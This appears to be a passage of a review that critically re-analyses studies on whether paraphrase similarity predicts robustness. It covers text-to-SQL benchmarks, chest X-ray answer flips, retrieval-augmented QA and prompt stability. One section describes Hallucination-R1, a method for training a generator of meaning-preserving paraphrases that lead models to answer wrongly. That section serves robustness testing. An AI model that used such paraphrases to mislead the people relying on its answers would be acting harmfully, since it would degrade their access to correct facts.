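Six models answered the original and reworded questions. For each model and benchmark, Safarzadeh and colleagues computed Kendall's coefficient, τ, between the rank and the change in accuracy. Here it is the share of pairs of ranks in which the more distant paraphrase has the higher accuracy, minus the share in which it has the lower. Suppose there were only five ranks, with these results:

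| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy (points) | −1 | −3 | −2 | −6 | −9 |

The five ranks make ten pairs. Accuracy is lower at the more distant rank in nine of them, all except ranks 2 and 3, so τ = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. A negative τ supports the hypothesis here, since a higher rank means less similarity. Because τ depends only on order, it would be the same if the last drop were 40 points instead of 9.

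These are the averages over the six models:

| Benchmark | Released | Average τ | Accuracy compared with the original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 | Lower from rank 1, and by more than 10 points at ranks 8–10 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 | Similar or slightly higher at ranks 1–3, then falling |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 | Slightly higher at first, lower from about rank 6 |
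| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 | Close to the original throughout |

The correlations for the older benchmarks are very strong, but each τ is calculated from ten points, and each point is an average over many questions. For Llama 3.1 405B on Spider, τ was −0.96, which means that only one of the 45 pairs of ranks was out of order. The trend in average accuracy is very consistent, but rank may still be a poor guide to individual paraphrases.

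Safarzadeh and colleagues describe the values on BIRD as close to zero. All six models had negative values, though the confidence interval included zero for five of them. With ten ranks and no relation, a single τ would be about 0.35 or more from zero, in either direction, roughly one time in five. The models answered the same paraphrases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. The slope on BIRD may be weak rather than zero.

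The study rules out some simple explanations better than GSM-SEM does. Question lengths were similar across ranks. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy also fell with rank among paraphrases that shared a similar proportion of words with the original, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the decline. The decline doesn't depend on GPT-5's style of paraphrasing either. When Llama 4 Maverick wrote the Spider paraphrases instead, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 77.05% on the originals to 69.11% at rank 10, and the accuracy of two other models fell by 6 and 8 points. These drops are smaller than those with GPT-5's paraphrases but follow the same trend.

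### Closeness to a memorised wording

Safarzadeh and colleagues think the models were probably trained on the older benchmarks. Copies of Spider's questions and answers have been public since 2018. A model trained on a question and its SQL query may be able to reproduce the query when given the same or very similar wording. As the wording changes, the model is less likely to reproduce the query from memory and more likely to have to work it out.

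A simple model makes the consequences clearer. Let *r* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly from memory, and *s* its accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = *r* + (1 − *r*)*s*

Suppose *s* is always 0.70. If the model recalls 30% of the answers when it is given the original wording (*r* = 0.30), its accuracy is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79. A moderate rewording that reduces *r* to 0.10 lowers accuracy to 0.73, and a more distant one that reduces *r* to zero lowers it to 0.70. Accuracy falls with distance even though the model is equally good at working out answers from every wording.

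On questions the model has never seen, *r* is zero for every wording, so the slope should be zero too. Similarity would have predicted robustness on Spider only because the original wording was in the training data. When a company writes a new prompt for its chatbot, the model has no memorised original, and a rewording might even do better than the original by resembling something else the model has seen often. The useful measure would then be distance from familiar text, a possibility that also arises when models repair familiar source code.

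The prediction depends on *s* staying constant. If more distant paraphrases are also harder to understand, *s* will fall and some of the slope will remain on new questions. The main question is therefore whether accuracy declines with distance when the model can't have memorised the answer.

BIRD is the closest to such a test in *SPENCE*, and its weaker slope supports the memorisation account. But all six models came out after BIRD, so they may have seen it too, just less often than Spider. There are also only four benchmarks, and Tao Yu was the lead author of the three older ones, so those three may share features other than age that make them sensitive to rewording.

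BIRD and Spider are also difficult for different reasons. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026) explains that BIRD has large databases with realistic values, and that its questions often need external knowledge. The review lists the main difficulty on Spider as composing the SQL, and on BIRD as scale and connecting the question to the right data. If most of a model's errors on BIRD come from the database, changing the grammar of the question may matter less there, whether or not the model has memorised anything.

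GPT-5's paraphrases also complicate the BIRD results. One BIRD question asks how many active and closed District Community Day Schools there are in Alpine County. All ten paraphrases ask about schools in general, presumably because the correct SQL query doesn't include the restriction. A model that takes the wording literally could therefore be marked wrong on the original and right on the paraphrases. Another original mentions the Elementary School District, and its paraphrases supply the corresponding database code, 52. These examples suggest that paraphrasing made some BIRD questions easier, which could explain why several models improved slightly on the closest paraphrases. Easier wording would raise accuracy at all ranks, though, so it doesn't obviously explain the weaker slope.

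The same rank may also correspond to different distances on different benchmarks. The paraphrases of the Alpine County question had normalised tree distances from 0.44 to 0.64, so even the closest one had a rather different structure from the original. If this is typical of BIRD, and Spider's closest paraphrases are much closer, the flat part of BIRD's curve could cover the same distances as the far end of Spider's. Safarzadeh and colleagues warn that ranks aren't comparable between questions, and the same caution should apply between benchmarks.

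Separate evidence also suggests that Spider was in models' training data. In *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL*, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did much worse on Termite, a new set of databases, than on Spider. Termite may be harder as well as unfamiliar, but this result and the fall in accuracy as the wording moves away together make memorisation of Spider quite plausible.

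### Bad paraphrases and awkward ones

Accuracy could also fall with distance if more distant paraphrases changed the question more often. One Spider question asks which countries the singers over 20 come from, but its paraphrase at rank 8 asks how many countries they come from. The model correctly returned a count, but Safarzadeh and colleagues include this among its failures because the expected answer was a list of countries.

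Human judges checked 300 Spider paraphrases from ranks 1, 5 and 10 to see how common such errors were. They rated more than 85% as equivalent to the original, with no systematic difference between ranks. Faulty paraphrases could therefore account for part of the overall drop in accuracy, but probably not for most of the decline across ranks. However, with 100 paraphrases per rank, the check could easily miss a five-point difference between ranks.

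Other studies have had more serious problems with faulty variants. *FormInv*, a protocol for testing whether models treat equivalent mathematical statements alike, found that 47% of one type of automatically generated paraphrase was incorrect. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added supposedly irrelevant clauses to mathematics problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with newly generated clauses and found a similar fall. It then kept only the 117 of 945 clauses that a second model judged truly irrelevant. The drops for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 shrank to between 0 and 2 points, none statistically significant. In most of the discarded problems, a reasonable reader might have used the extra information.

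Even a correct paraphrase may be harder for a model to answer. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, tested this with addition problems in seven wordings. Llama 2 7B did best when the request began "Find the sum of" and worst when it began "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values". They then trained the model on some of the sums, so they knew which ones it had seen. For numbers of some lengths, it did better on new sums in an easy wording than on familiar sums in a hard one.

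Clumsy phrasing could also explain the decline in accuracy that *SPENCE* attributes to memorisation. Asked for ten distinct versions of a short question, GPT-5 may run out of natural wordings and produce clumsier ones. The closest paraphrase of the Alpine County question starts with "How many schools", and the most distant with "Provide the count of schools". If clumsiness increases with distance from the original wording, accuracy should fall even on new questions. This alone doesn't explain why the decline is so much weaker on BIRD, but it could in combination with BIRD's other difficulties.

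### Does memorisation explain the mathematics results?

Models have memorised some of GSM8K. Singh and colleagues describe a problem about mixing two drinks, in which the peach drink is four-sixths water. A faulty variant, which they later excluded, changed this to 60%. Llama 4 Maverick repeated the 60% but calculated with the original two-thirds. It therefore gave the original answer of 14 litres instead of 13.4.

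Their results on other benchmarks resemble the age pattern in *SPENCE*. They rewrote problems from three sources and ran Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash on them. On BIG-Bench Hard, from 2022, both models lost about 5 points. On LogicBench, from 2024, one lost 0.6 and the other gained 2.6. On NLR-BIRD, from late 2025, both gained about 3. These results are consistent with rewriting hurting accuracy only on memorised problems, but two models and three quite different tasks can't establish that. The quality of the variants is also uncertain. In one BIG-Bench Hard example, a restaurant has happy hour from 2pm to 5pm and serves dinner from 5pm to 10pm. The question asks for a period that covers both, but the listed answer is 2pm to 8pm, which leaves out the last two hours of dinner.

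Rewriting the original problems with new stories lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Doing the same to the GSM-Symbolic problems, whose numbers had already been changed, increased the average drop from 2.36 to 4.02 points, a further 1.7. A memorised answer is usually wrong once the numbers have changed, so difficulty recalling it should explain little of this further drop. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that lost access to memorised answers explains only a minor part of the 2.3-point drop on the original problems.

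Models could have memorised methods as well as answers. A model might reuse memorised steps when only the numbers change, but fail to connect the problem to those steps when the story changes. This would explain why rewriting also lowers accuracy on GSM-Symbolic. The extra steps and confusing units that Singh and colleagues found would explain it too, without any memorisation. Faulty variants are a less likely explanation for GSM8K-SEM, because human reviewers checked every variant.

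Memorisation is therefore a good explanation for much of the slope on Spider, but for GSM-SEM the added difficulty of the new stories seems at least as likely. To separate these explanations, one could write new problems, rewrite their stories in the same way, and compare variants that need the same number of steps. If memorisation is responsible, accuracy shouldn't depend on how close a variant is to its original.

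## Chest X-ray questions: a strong correlation between groups, a weak one between pairs

PSF-Med (2026), a benchmark maintained by SAIL Lab at the University of New Haven, tests whether a model gives the same yes-or-no answer when someone rephrases a question about a chest X-ray. For example, Google's medical model MedGemma 4B answered yes to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" and no to "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?" about the same image.

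In this benchmark, similarity and flipping correlate at −0.09 across individual pairs of questions, while distance and flip rate correlate at 0.89 across five types of paraphrase. Both signs fit the hypothesis, since a larger distance means a lower similarity, but the first correlation suggests that similarity is a nearly useless predictor of flips, and the second suggests that it is an excellent one.

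### How the benchmark counts flips

PSF-Med contains 26,850 questions and 92,856 paraphrases, with chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. About four in five questions ask whether a particular finding is present. The paraphrases swap words, restructure the sentence, change its scope, make it more or less specific, or use a negation. Nine vision-language models, which take an image and text as input, answered the questions.

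A question counts as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different answer from the original. The nine models' flip rates ranged from 3% to 37%. The rate depends on how many paraphrases a question has. On the American images, MedGemma 4B flipped on 12.4% of questions with three paraphrases, 15.1% of those with four and 18.2% of those with five.

Only 4.8% of individual pairs had different answers. If each paraphrase independently had a 4.8% chance of flipping the answer, the share of questions with at least one flip would be 13.7% (1 − 0.952³) for three paraphrases, 17.9% for four and 21.8% for five. The actual rates are a little lower, so flips cluster somewhat in certain questions. A similarity score describes a single pair, so the pairwise rate is the better one to test it against.

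A low flip rate isn't always a good sign. LLaVA-Rad, another medical model, changed its answer on only 0.8% of the Spanish pairs, but it had said yes to more than 98% of the original questions. MedGemma 27B had one of the lower flip rates, yet 85% of its answers stayed the same without the X-ray. Answers can also flip without much effect on accuracy. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) paraphrased questions about pathology slides for four systems and found no detectable change in accuracy, although 8–23% of the answers changed.

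Newer general-purpose models also flip their answers. In August 2026, SAIL Lab tested several on the 500 hardest questions from each country, and their pairwise flip rates ranged from 5.7% for Kimi K3 to 11.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### A tiny p-value and a poor forecast

The researchers measured similarity with BioClinicalBERT, an embedding model for medical text. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.966 for paraphrases that caused a flip and 0.969 for those that didn't. The p-value was below 10⁻²⁴, so a difference this large would almost never arise by chance if similarity and flipping were unrelated. But the correlation between similarity and flipping was −0.09, so similarity explains only 0.8% of the variance in flips.

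These results are compatible because a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as on the strength of the relation. A correlation of 0.09 would have a p-value of about 0.37 with 100 pairs, but 10⁻²⁴ with about 13,000. *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research* shows this with simulated groups whose means always differ by 0.15 standard deviations. The p-value shrinks towards zero as the total sample grows from 100 to 9,000.

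If 15% of pairs flip, which is roughly the average over the five types of paraphrase, a correlation of −0.09 means that a paraphrase one standard deviation less similar than average has a flip risk of about 18% instead of 15%. A tester who had time to check only a few paraphrases would gain little by starting with the least similar ones.

This correlation wasn't calculated within each question, so the relation among the paraphrases of a single question could be stronger or weaker. The researchers had also removed pairs with a similarity below 0.90, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. However, widening the range would bring in more paraphrases that change the question, and a model should sometimes answer those differently.

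### One type of paraphrase produces the strong correlation

The correlation of 0.89 compares the average distance of each type of paraphrase with its flip rate:

| Type of paraphrase | Average distance | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scope or quantity | 0.229 | 10.4% |
| Word substitution | 0.237 | 7.7% |
| More or less specific | 0.250 | 7.2% |
| Sentence restructuring | 0.253 | 8.3% |
| Negation | 0.274 | 39.4% |

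The distances appear to be Euclidean distances between embeddings of length 1. A cosine similarity of 0.969 corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.969) = 0.249, which is about the middle of the column.

Recalculated from these five rows, the Pearson correlation is about 0.79, not the published 0.89. Rounding is too small to explain the difference, and weighting each type by its number of paraphrases in the benchmark also gives 0.79. If there were no underlying relation, five points would still show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

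The positive correlation comes entirely from the negation row. Without it, the recalculated correlation across the other four types is about −0.70, and the type closest to the originals has the highest flip rate. This isn't good evidence for a reverse relation, since four unrelated points give a correlation at least this strong 30% of the time. Even with all five types, Spearman's coefficient is only 0.30.

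Machine translation has had the same problem with outliers. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined how well automatic scores for translation systems matched human ratings. For 22 English–German systems, the correlation between a score called YiSi-2 and the human ratings was 0.92. When they removed two systems that were much worse than the rest, the correlation fell to −0.01, which means YiSi-2 was useful for identifying very bad systems but not for ranking the others.

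Negation is also the type of paraphrase most likely to change the correct answer. A model that answers yes to "Is there an effusion?" and no to "Can you rule out an effusion?" is consistent. The researchers used pattern matching to remove such mismatches, but when they later asked a language model whether each original and its paraphrase implied one another clinically, it judged 93.3% of the negation paraphrases not equivalent. Many of the flips counted in the 39.4% may therefore have been correct answers to a different question.

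The rejection rate seems inconsistent with the benchmark's final breakdown, which lists 16,714 negation paraphrases as having passed this check. If those were the remaining 6.7%, there would have been about 250,000 before the check, far more than all the paraphrases in PSF-Med. The two figures may refer to different sets, or one of them may be wrong.

Faulty negations don't account for all flips. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested a version of MedGemma 4B that they had trained to be more consistent. Its answers flipped on 114 of 861 questions about the Spanish images, and still flipped on 104 of those after they excluded paraphrases that reversed the question or changed the task.

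### How averaging inflates the correlation

Even without an outlier, averaging can inflate a correlation. In epidemiology, the ecological fallacy is the assumption that a relation between groups also holds for individuals. *Bats, bugs, and babies* gives an invented example of sixteen people in four groups, where two variables correlate at 0.998 across the group averages but at −0.07 across the individuals. Within each group, people with higher values of one variable tend to have lower values of the other, and averaging hides this.

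In PSF-Med, the average distance for each paraphrase type is between 0.229 and 0.274, and the standard deviation within each type is between 0.035 and 0.057. The spread within a type is therefore about as large as the gap between the highest and lowest averages. If the types are equally common, about 90% of the variance in distance is within types, and averaging by type removes it.

The correlation across pairs combines a part between types and a part within them:

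*r* = √(*b*ₓ*b*ᵧ) · *r*(between) + √((1 − *b*ₓ)(1 − *b*ᵧ)) · *r*(within)

Here *b*ₓ is the share of the variance in distance that lies between types, and *b*ᵧ is the share of the variance in flips that does. From the published averages and standard deviations, *b*ₓ is about 0.10 and *b*ᵧ about 0.12. The first part is then √(0.10 × 0.12) × 0.79, or about 0.09.

That is already as strong as the pair-level correlation. If both correlations come from the same pairs, similarity and flips would be almost uncorrelated within each type, and similarity would barely help predict which of two word substitutions, or which of two negations, causes a flip. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and the researchers don't report the correlation within types, which would settle the question. But it suggests that even the correlation of −0.09 mostly reflects the difference between negations and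 all other variants.

### Similarity thresholds as filters

The researchers chose the 0.90 threshold after inspecting 100 pairs. Two annotators judged the pairs above 0.90 to be equivalent, with 94% agreement, while pairs below 0.85 often differed in meaning. The threshold applies only to BioClinicalBERT. With CodeBERT, even unrelated programs would score above 0.90.

PSF-Med warns that a stricter threshold would exclude more of the difficult cases. Models would then look more robust simply because the test had become easier. This effect should be modest, though, because the correlation is only −0.09 and flipped and stable pairs have almost the same range of similarities.

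Even a strict similarity filter can miss many failures. The researchers selected 158 flips by MedGemma 4B for closer study, including only pairs with a similarity above 0.95. The average is 0.97. Raising the filter's threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 would therefore not remove any of these pairs.

Some of the 158 pairs are not clearly equivalent. In one, "collapsed lung" replaces "pneumothorax", which is air between the lung and the chest wall. In another, "lung collapse" replaces "atelectasis", in which part of the lung loses its air. People use "collapsed lung" for both conditions, so the first paraphrase is more ambiguous than the original. Embeddings also often fail to capture negation, which helps explain why so many doubtful negation paraphrases passed the filter.

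The later check by GPT-5-mini addresses equivalence more directly. Its verdicts agreed with those of a Claude Haiku model on 91.6–94.4% of pairs, and clinicians audited 1,200 pairs.

### A feature inside the model predicts flips better

To find out what causes flips, the researchers looked at MedGemma 4B's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent its input at each layer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits each hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature at layer 17 of 34 changed a lot in many of the 158 pairs.

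This feature responds to formal phrasing. Its activation was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?", which asks about the same condition. It responds to more than particular words, since "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" gave 342 but "Any evidence of X here?" gave only 68. MedGemma tended to answer "no" more readily to formal questions and "yes" more readily to casual ones. Exceptions include its "no" to "Does this show atelectasis?" and its "yes" to "Is there evidence of lung collapse?"

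The feature predicted flips with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76, meaning that a randomly chosen flipped case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stable one about 76% of the time. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, a correlation of −0.09 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57 if 15% of pairs flip and the similarities of flipped and stable pairs follow bell curves of equal width. The comparison is approximate, and the researchers found the feature by studying this model's flips, so its AUC could be lower on new questions.

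They also tested whether the feature helps to cause flips. Removing its change from the paraphrase's hidden state undid on average 45% of the shift between yes and no, and fully reversed 23 of the 158 flips. Setting the feature to zero for every question cut the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% on the American images and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Doing the same to an unrelated feature of similar strength lowered the flip rate only to 15.4%. Formality therefore causes some of the flips in this model, but not all of them.

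A good measure of meaning would ignore formality, so a tester would have to know that this particular model is sensitive to formality and measure it separately. Measuring the feature's response to a paraphrase also requires running about half the model on that paraphrase.

The model's uncertainty about the original question is a signal that takes less compute to obtain. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured it with entropy, which is highest when yes and no are equally likely. Entropy predicted which questions would flip, with an AUC of 0.82. But it can't be used to tell which paraphrase of a question is risky, because all of them get the same score.

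### Different models flip on different questions

A similarity score computed from the two texts gives the same prediction for every model, so it can work well for many models only if their answers tend to flip on the same questions. In PSF-Med, that tendency was weak, with an average correlation of 0.07 between two models' flips. The highest correlation was 0.43, between MedGemma 1.5 4B and RadFM, and many were close to zero or negative.

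This limits how well any such score could predict flips. If a score correlated at *r* with the flips of each of many models, those flips would have to correlate with one another at *r*² or more on average. With an average of 0.07, the score's correlation could therefore be at most about √0.07 = 0.26. The limit is looser for a handful of models, and it applies to whole questions, whereas a similarity score rates single paraphrases.

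Unequal flip rates explain part of the disagreement. If one model flips on 3% of questions and another on 37%, the correlation between them is at most 0.23, even when every question that flips the first also flips the second. The models may therefore share more weaknesses than an average correlation of 0.07 suggests.

The newer models also have trouble with different sets of images. On the hardest American questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest flip rate in SAIL Lab's comparison (5.2%) and GPT-5-mini the highest (11.2%). On the hardest Spanish questions, the order reversed, with GPT-5-mini lowest (2.4%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 highest (11.8%).

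*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that, for ordinary text prompts too, the best wording of a request varies between models. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each request, checked them by hand, and ranked all eleven wordings for each of seven chat models by how well the model responded. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, where 1 is complete agreement. It averaged 0.24 for all seven models and 0.44 for the three Llama 2 models, which seems to show much better agreement within a family.

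However, *W* is higher by chance when there are fewer rankings. Unrelated rankings from *k* models give an average *W* of 1/*k*, which is 0.14 for seven models and 0.33 for three. The formula (*kW* − 1)/(*k* − 1) converts *W* into the average Spearman correlation between two models. That correlation is about 0.11 for all seven models and 0.16 for the Llama models, so rankings of which wordings are bad agree only weakly, even within the same model family.

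## Question answering: equally close rewordings with unequal effects

The chest X-ray tests give the model the image that contains the answer, but many question-answering systems must first find the text that contains it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, and a language model writes an answer from the question and those passages. Rewording the question can cause the retriever to find the wrong passages or cause the language model to use them incorrectly.

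*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested five perturbations on questions from Natural Questions (real Google searches), HotpotQA (questions that need several passages) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). GPT-4o wrote formal, ambiguous and redundant variants of each question. One original question asks when the Cannes film festival takes place. Its formal variant is "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?" and its ambiguous one is "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?" The redundant variant adds that the festival celebrates cinema and attracts film-makers from all over the world. For the other two perturbations, a program misspelled 10% or 25% of the words by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, as in "takr place".

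### The order of similarity and the order of damage

Perçin and colleagues used the embedding model multilingual-e5-base to measure the average cosine similarity of each kind of variant to the originals. The formal variants and those with 10% typos were closest to the originals, and the redundant ones were furthest away.

The table shows how much each perturbation lowered recall, averaged over the three collections. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the retriever places among its first five results. BGE and Contriever search by comparing embeddings, while BM25 matches words.

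| Perturbation | Similarity to the original | BGE (points) | Contriever (points) | BM25 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tone | One of the two highest | 2.2 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Typos, 10% | One of the two highest | 9.7 | 9.2 | 8.6 |
| Ambiguity | In between | 8.7 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Typos, 25% | In between | 20.8 | 19.7 | 17.7 |
| Redundant wording | Lowest | 5.8 | 4.2 | 16.2 |

With both embedding retrievers, even 10% typos lowered recall more than redundant wording did on all three collections, although the redundant variants would have done the most harm if damage followed similarity. Typos at 25% did more damage than redundant wording in 10 of the 12 combinations of retriever and collection (the study also tested a second version of BM25), and ambiguity did so in 8. These figures support well Perçin and colleagues' conclusion that similarity can't fully explain the drops. But the figures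 are averages for whole groups, so similarity might still help to rank two variants of the same kind.

Like the X-ray models, the retrievers differ in which rewordings hurt their performance. Redundant wording lowered Contriever's score by 4.2 points and BM25's by 16.2, although both received the same questions. This is probably because BM25 matches the added words to irrelevant documents, whereas an embedding of the whole question still mostly reflects its topic.

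Two of the perturbations don't test the effect of similarity alone. GPT-4o wrote the ambiguous variants under instructions to make the question unclear to answer, so a worse result may be appropriate. The redundant variants contain related facts, some of which may help the search.

Perçin and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model (here GPT-2 Large) assigns a text a lower probability. GPT-4o's variants had lower perplexity than the originals, and those with typos had higher. They infer that unnatural wording doesn't explain the damage. That seems right for GPT-4o's variants, which lowered recall despite reading more naturally than the originals. It's less convincing for the typos, which raised perplexity and did the most damage to the embedding retrievers.

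Some of GPT-4o's rewrites may also have changed the question by accident, since it didn't see the correct answers. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA was 37.0% for the original questions, 36.4% for paraphrases by a language model that were written with access to the answer, and 27.4% for paraphrases written without it. One paraphrase written without the answer changed a question about somebody's nationality into one about their ethnic background. However, formal rewording lowered BGE's recall on HotpotQA by only 2.5 points, so such errors probably did little harm there.

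### Failures of search and failures of reading

To separate retrieval from answering, Perçin and colleagues tested three small answering models without a retriever. In the "closed-book" test, the models answered from memory. In the "oracle" test, they always received the correct documents, so any drop in performance had to come from how they handled the question.

Typos greatly reduced accuracy in the closed-book test, but the models mostly recovered when given the correct documents, especially when only 10% of the words contained typos. In a complete system, typos therefore seem to hurt accuracy mainly by disrupting the search. Redundant wording had little effect on the answering models for Natural Questions and HotpotQA but caused large drops on BioASQ, even with the correct documents. BGE's recall on BioASQ fell by only 3 points for the same variants, so the drops there came mainly from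 the answering step.

The researchers also correlated the change in the complete system's answers with the change at each step, across individual variants. These are the results for BGE combined with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Perturbation | Collection | Correlation with change in recall | Correlation with change in oracle answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant wording | BioASQ | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Redundant wording | Natural Questions | 0.31 | 0.11 |
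| Typos, 25% | BioASQ | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Typos, 25% | Natural Questions | 0.40 | 0.03 |

So the same perturbation can hurt performance at different steps, depending on the questions. None of these correlations is strong; the highest for any combination of retriever and model was 0.47. Even the measured change in recall, which a tester can know only after running the search, explained at most 22% of the variance in how the final answers changed.

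*Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) also found unequal effects among rewrites that had all passed a similarity filter, in this case a cosine similarity above 0.7. More polite wording lowered recall by 6.5% of its original value, typos by 18.5%, and translation into Afrikaans and back by 19.6%. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the polite questions were about seven word pieces longer than the originals and the translated ones were slightly shorter. The polite questions may have been closer in meaning to the originals, because rewrites that pass the same threshold can still differ in similarity.

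A small change to a question can do a lot of harm when it alters the word that identifies the subject. For example, in a question about which company produced HMS Blankney, translation changed the ship's name to "HMS Blankey". On PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works, rewording lowered performance by 22.5% with retrieval and by 10.8% without it. Casual wording hardly affected the models when they answered from memory, so most of its harm came from retrieval.

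### Paraphrases trained to break an answer

Rewording a factual question can also lead a model to answer incorrectly when there is no search step. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small language model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead another model to answer it incorrectly. During training, a paraphrase earned no reward if a judge model classified its meaning as changed. Otherwise, the reward depended on how wrong the resulting answer was and how much the paraphrase differed from other paraphrases of the same question.

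They then tested several models on questions that each model had first answered correctly. On the SimpleQuestions dataset, GPT-5 answered wrongly after a single paraphrase 9.9% of the time, and after at least one of five paraphrases for 26.0% of the questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%.

These rates include the correct answers that a model loses but not those it gains. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B lost 45.5% of its correct answers after a single paraphrase of each question. When Faghih and colleagues tested the same model on paraphrased TruthfulQA questions, its average accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 44.8% on the original wordings. The two studies used different paraphrases and graders, but much of the contrast is probably because the 45.5% figure covers only questions that the model first answered correctly.

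Training the generator also made little difference on TruthfulQA. DeepSeek-V3, a large model with no such training, wrote paraphrases that broke 50.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers, compared with 45.5% for the trained generator. The trained generator's figure is lower partly because fewer of its paraphrases were valid (87.5%, against 97.7% for DeepSeek-V3). Dividing each failure rate by the share of valid paraphrases gives about 52% for both. Harmful paraphrases of these questions are therefore common, and a model doesn't need special training to produce them.

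Yu and colleagues looked for features that distinguish the paraphrases that broke an answer from those that kept it. On average, the harmful paraphrases were slightly longer and somewhat more grammatically complex, and they used fewer noun-based constructions (such as "the discovery of" in place of "who discovered"). But the two groups overlapped heavily in length and complexity, and the differences were too small for a tester to identify the harmful ones reliably.

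They also compared two distances, both computed from hidden states halfway through Qwen2.5-3B. One, *d*(Q), is the distance between the original question and the paraphrase. The other, *d*(QA), is the distance between the same two questions with the model's answers attached. They then subtracted one from the other:

Δ = *d*(QA) − *d*(Q)

When the paraphrase broke the answer, Δ was mostly positive, meaning that adding the answers usually moved the texts apart. When it didn't, Δ was negative or near zero, so adding the answers usually brought the texts together or kept them close. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that paraphrases with the same meaning can lead to different responses.

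But this is nearly what one would expect, because the second distance, *d*(QA), largely measures the failure itself. Each combined text ends with its answer, and the embedding comes from the last word piece, so a different answer is likely to increase *d*(QA) however the question was reworded. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is "Greek" and a paraphrase leads the model to answer "film". If both answers had been "Greek", the two texts would have ended identically.

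It also can't forecast a failure, because computing it requires the answer to the paraphrase. A forecast would have to rely on *d*(Q), and the paper reports no correlation between that distance and failure.

Further training can change a model's robustness while the questions stay the same. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their paraphrases paired with the correct answers, then tested it on DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases of SimpleQuestions. The share of questions for which it answered every valid paraphrase correctly rose from 5.7% to 18.3%. A score computed from the questions alone couldn't have predicted this improvement.

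### Words that go with stable answers

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider range of requests, including code, creative writing and mathematics. It appeared at a conference in July 2026 and as a preprint that August. Both versions report the same experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, two for each of five strategies: paraphrasing, adding irrelevant background, changing the style, introducing ambiguity, and adding typos and messy spacing. Including the originals, there were 132,000 prompts. Qwen-plus answered them all, and Grok 4 Fast graded the answers from 1 to 100.

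For each variant, the researchers computed the displacement of its embedding:

Δ**v** = **v**(variant) − **v**(original)

The average distance ranged from about 0.07 for ambiguity to 0.36 for typos and messy spacing. The strategies also moved the embeddings in different directions, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.22 between the displacements of different strategies. An ordinary similarity score reflects how far an embedding moved but not the direction, which carries some information about the kind of change.

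Xie and colleagues don't report output quality by strategy, so their results don't show whether larger displacements do more harm. The harm may not differ fivefold just because the distances do. Ambiguity barely moved the embeddings in their study, but it was among the more harmful perturbations in the retrieval study.

Their main result concerns the original instructions. For each one, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the eleven scores and fitted a line:

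mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The line explains 70% of the variance in mean scores. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and conclude that prompts with better results are also more stable. But part of the relation is arithmetic. If ten answers score 90 and the eleventh scores 30, the low score reduces the mean from 90 to 84.5 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 17. The judge also saw all eleven answers together, with instructions to give different scores even for subtle differences, so the grading adds to the spread.

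The relation may also be weaker for typical instructions. The researchers split the 12,000 instructions at the median of their mean scores and the median of their standard deviations, and 3,247 fell in the group with high scores and low spread. About 3,000 would fall there if the two measures were unrelated, and about 4,900 if both were normally distributed and as strongly correlated as reported. A minority of poor and very variable instructions may therefore account for much of the reported correlation.

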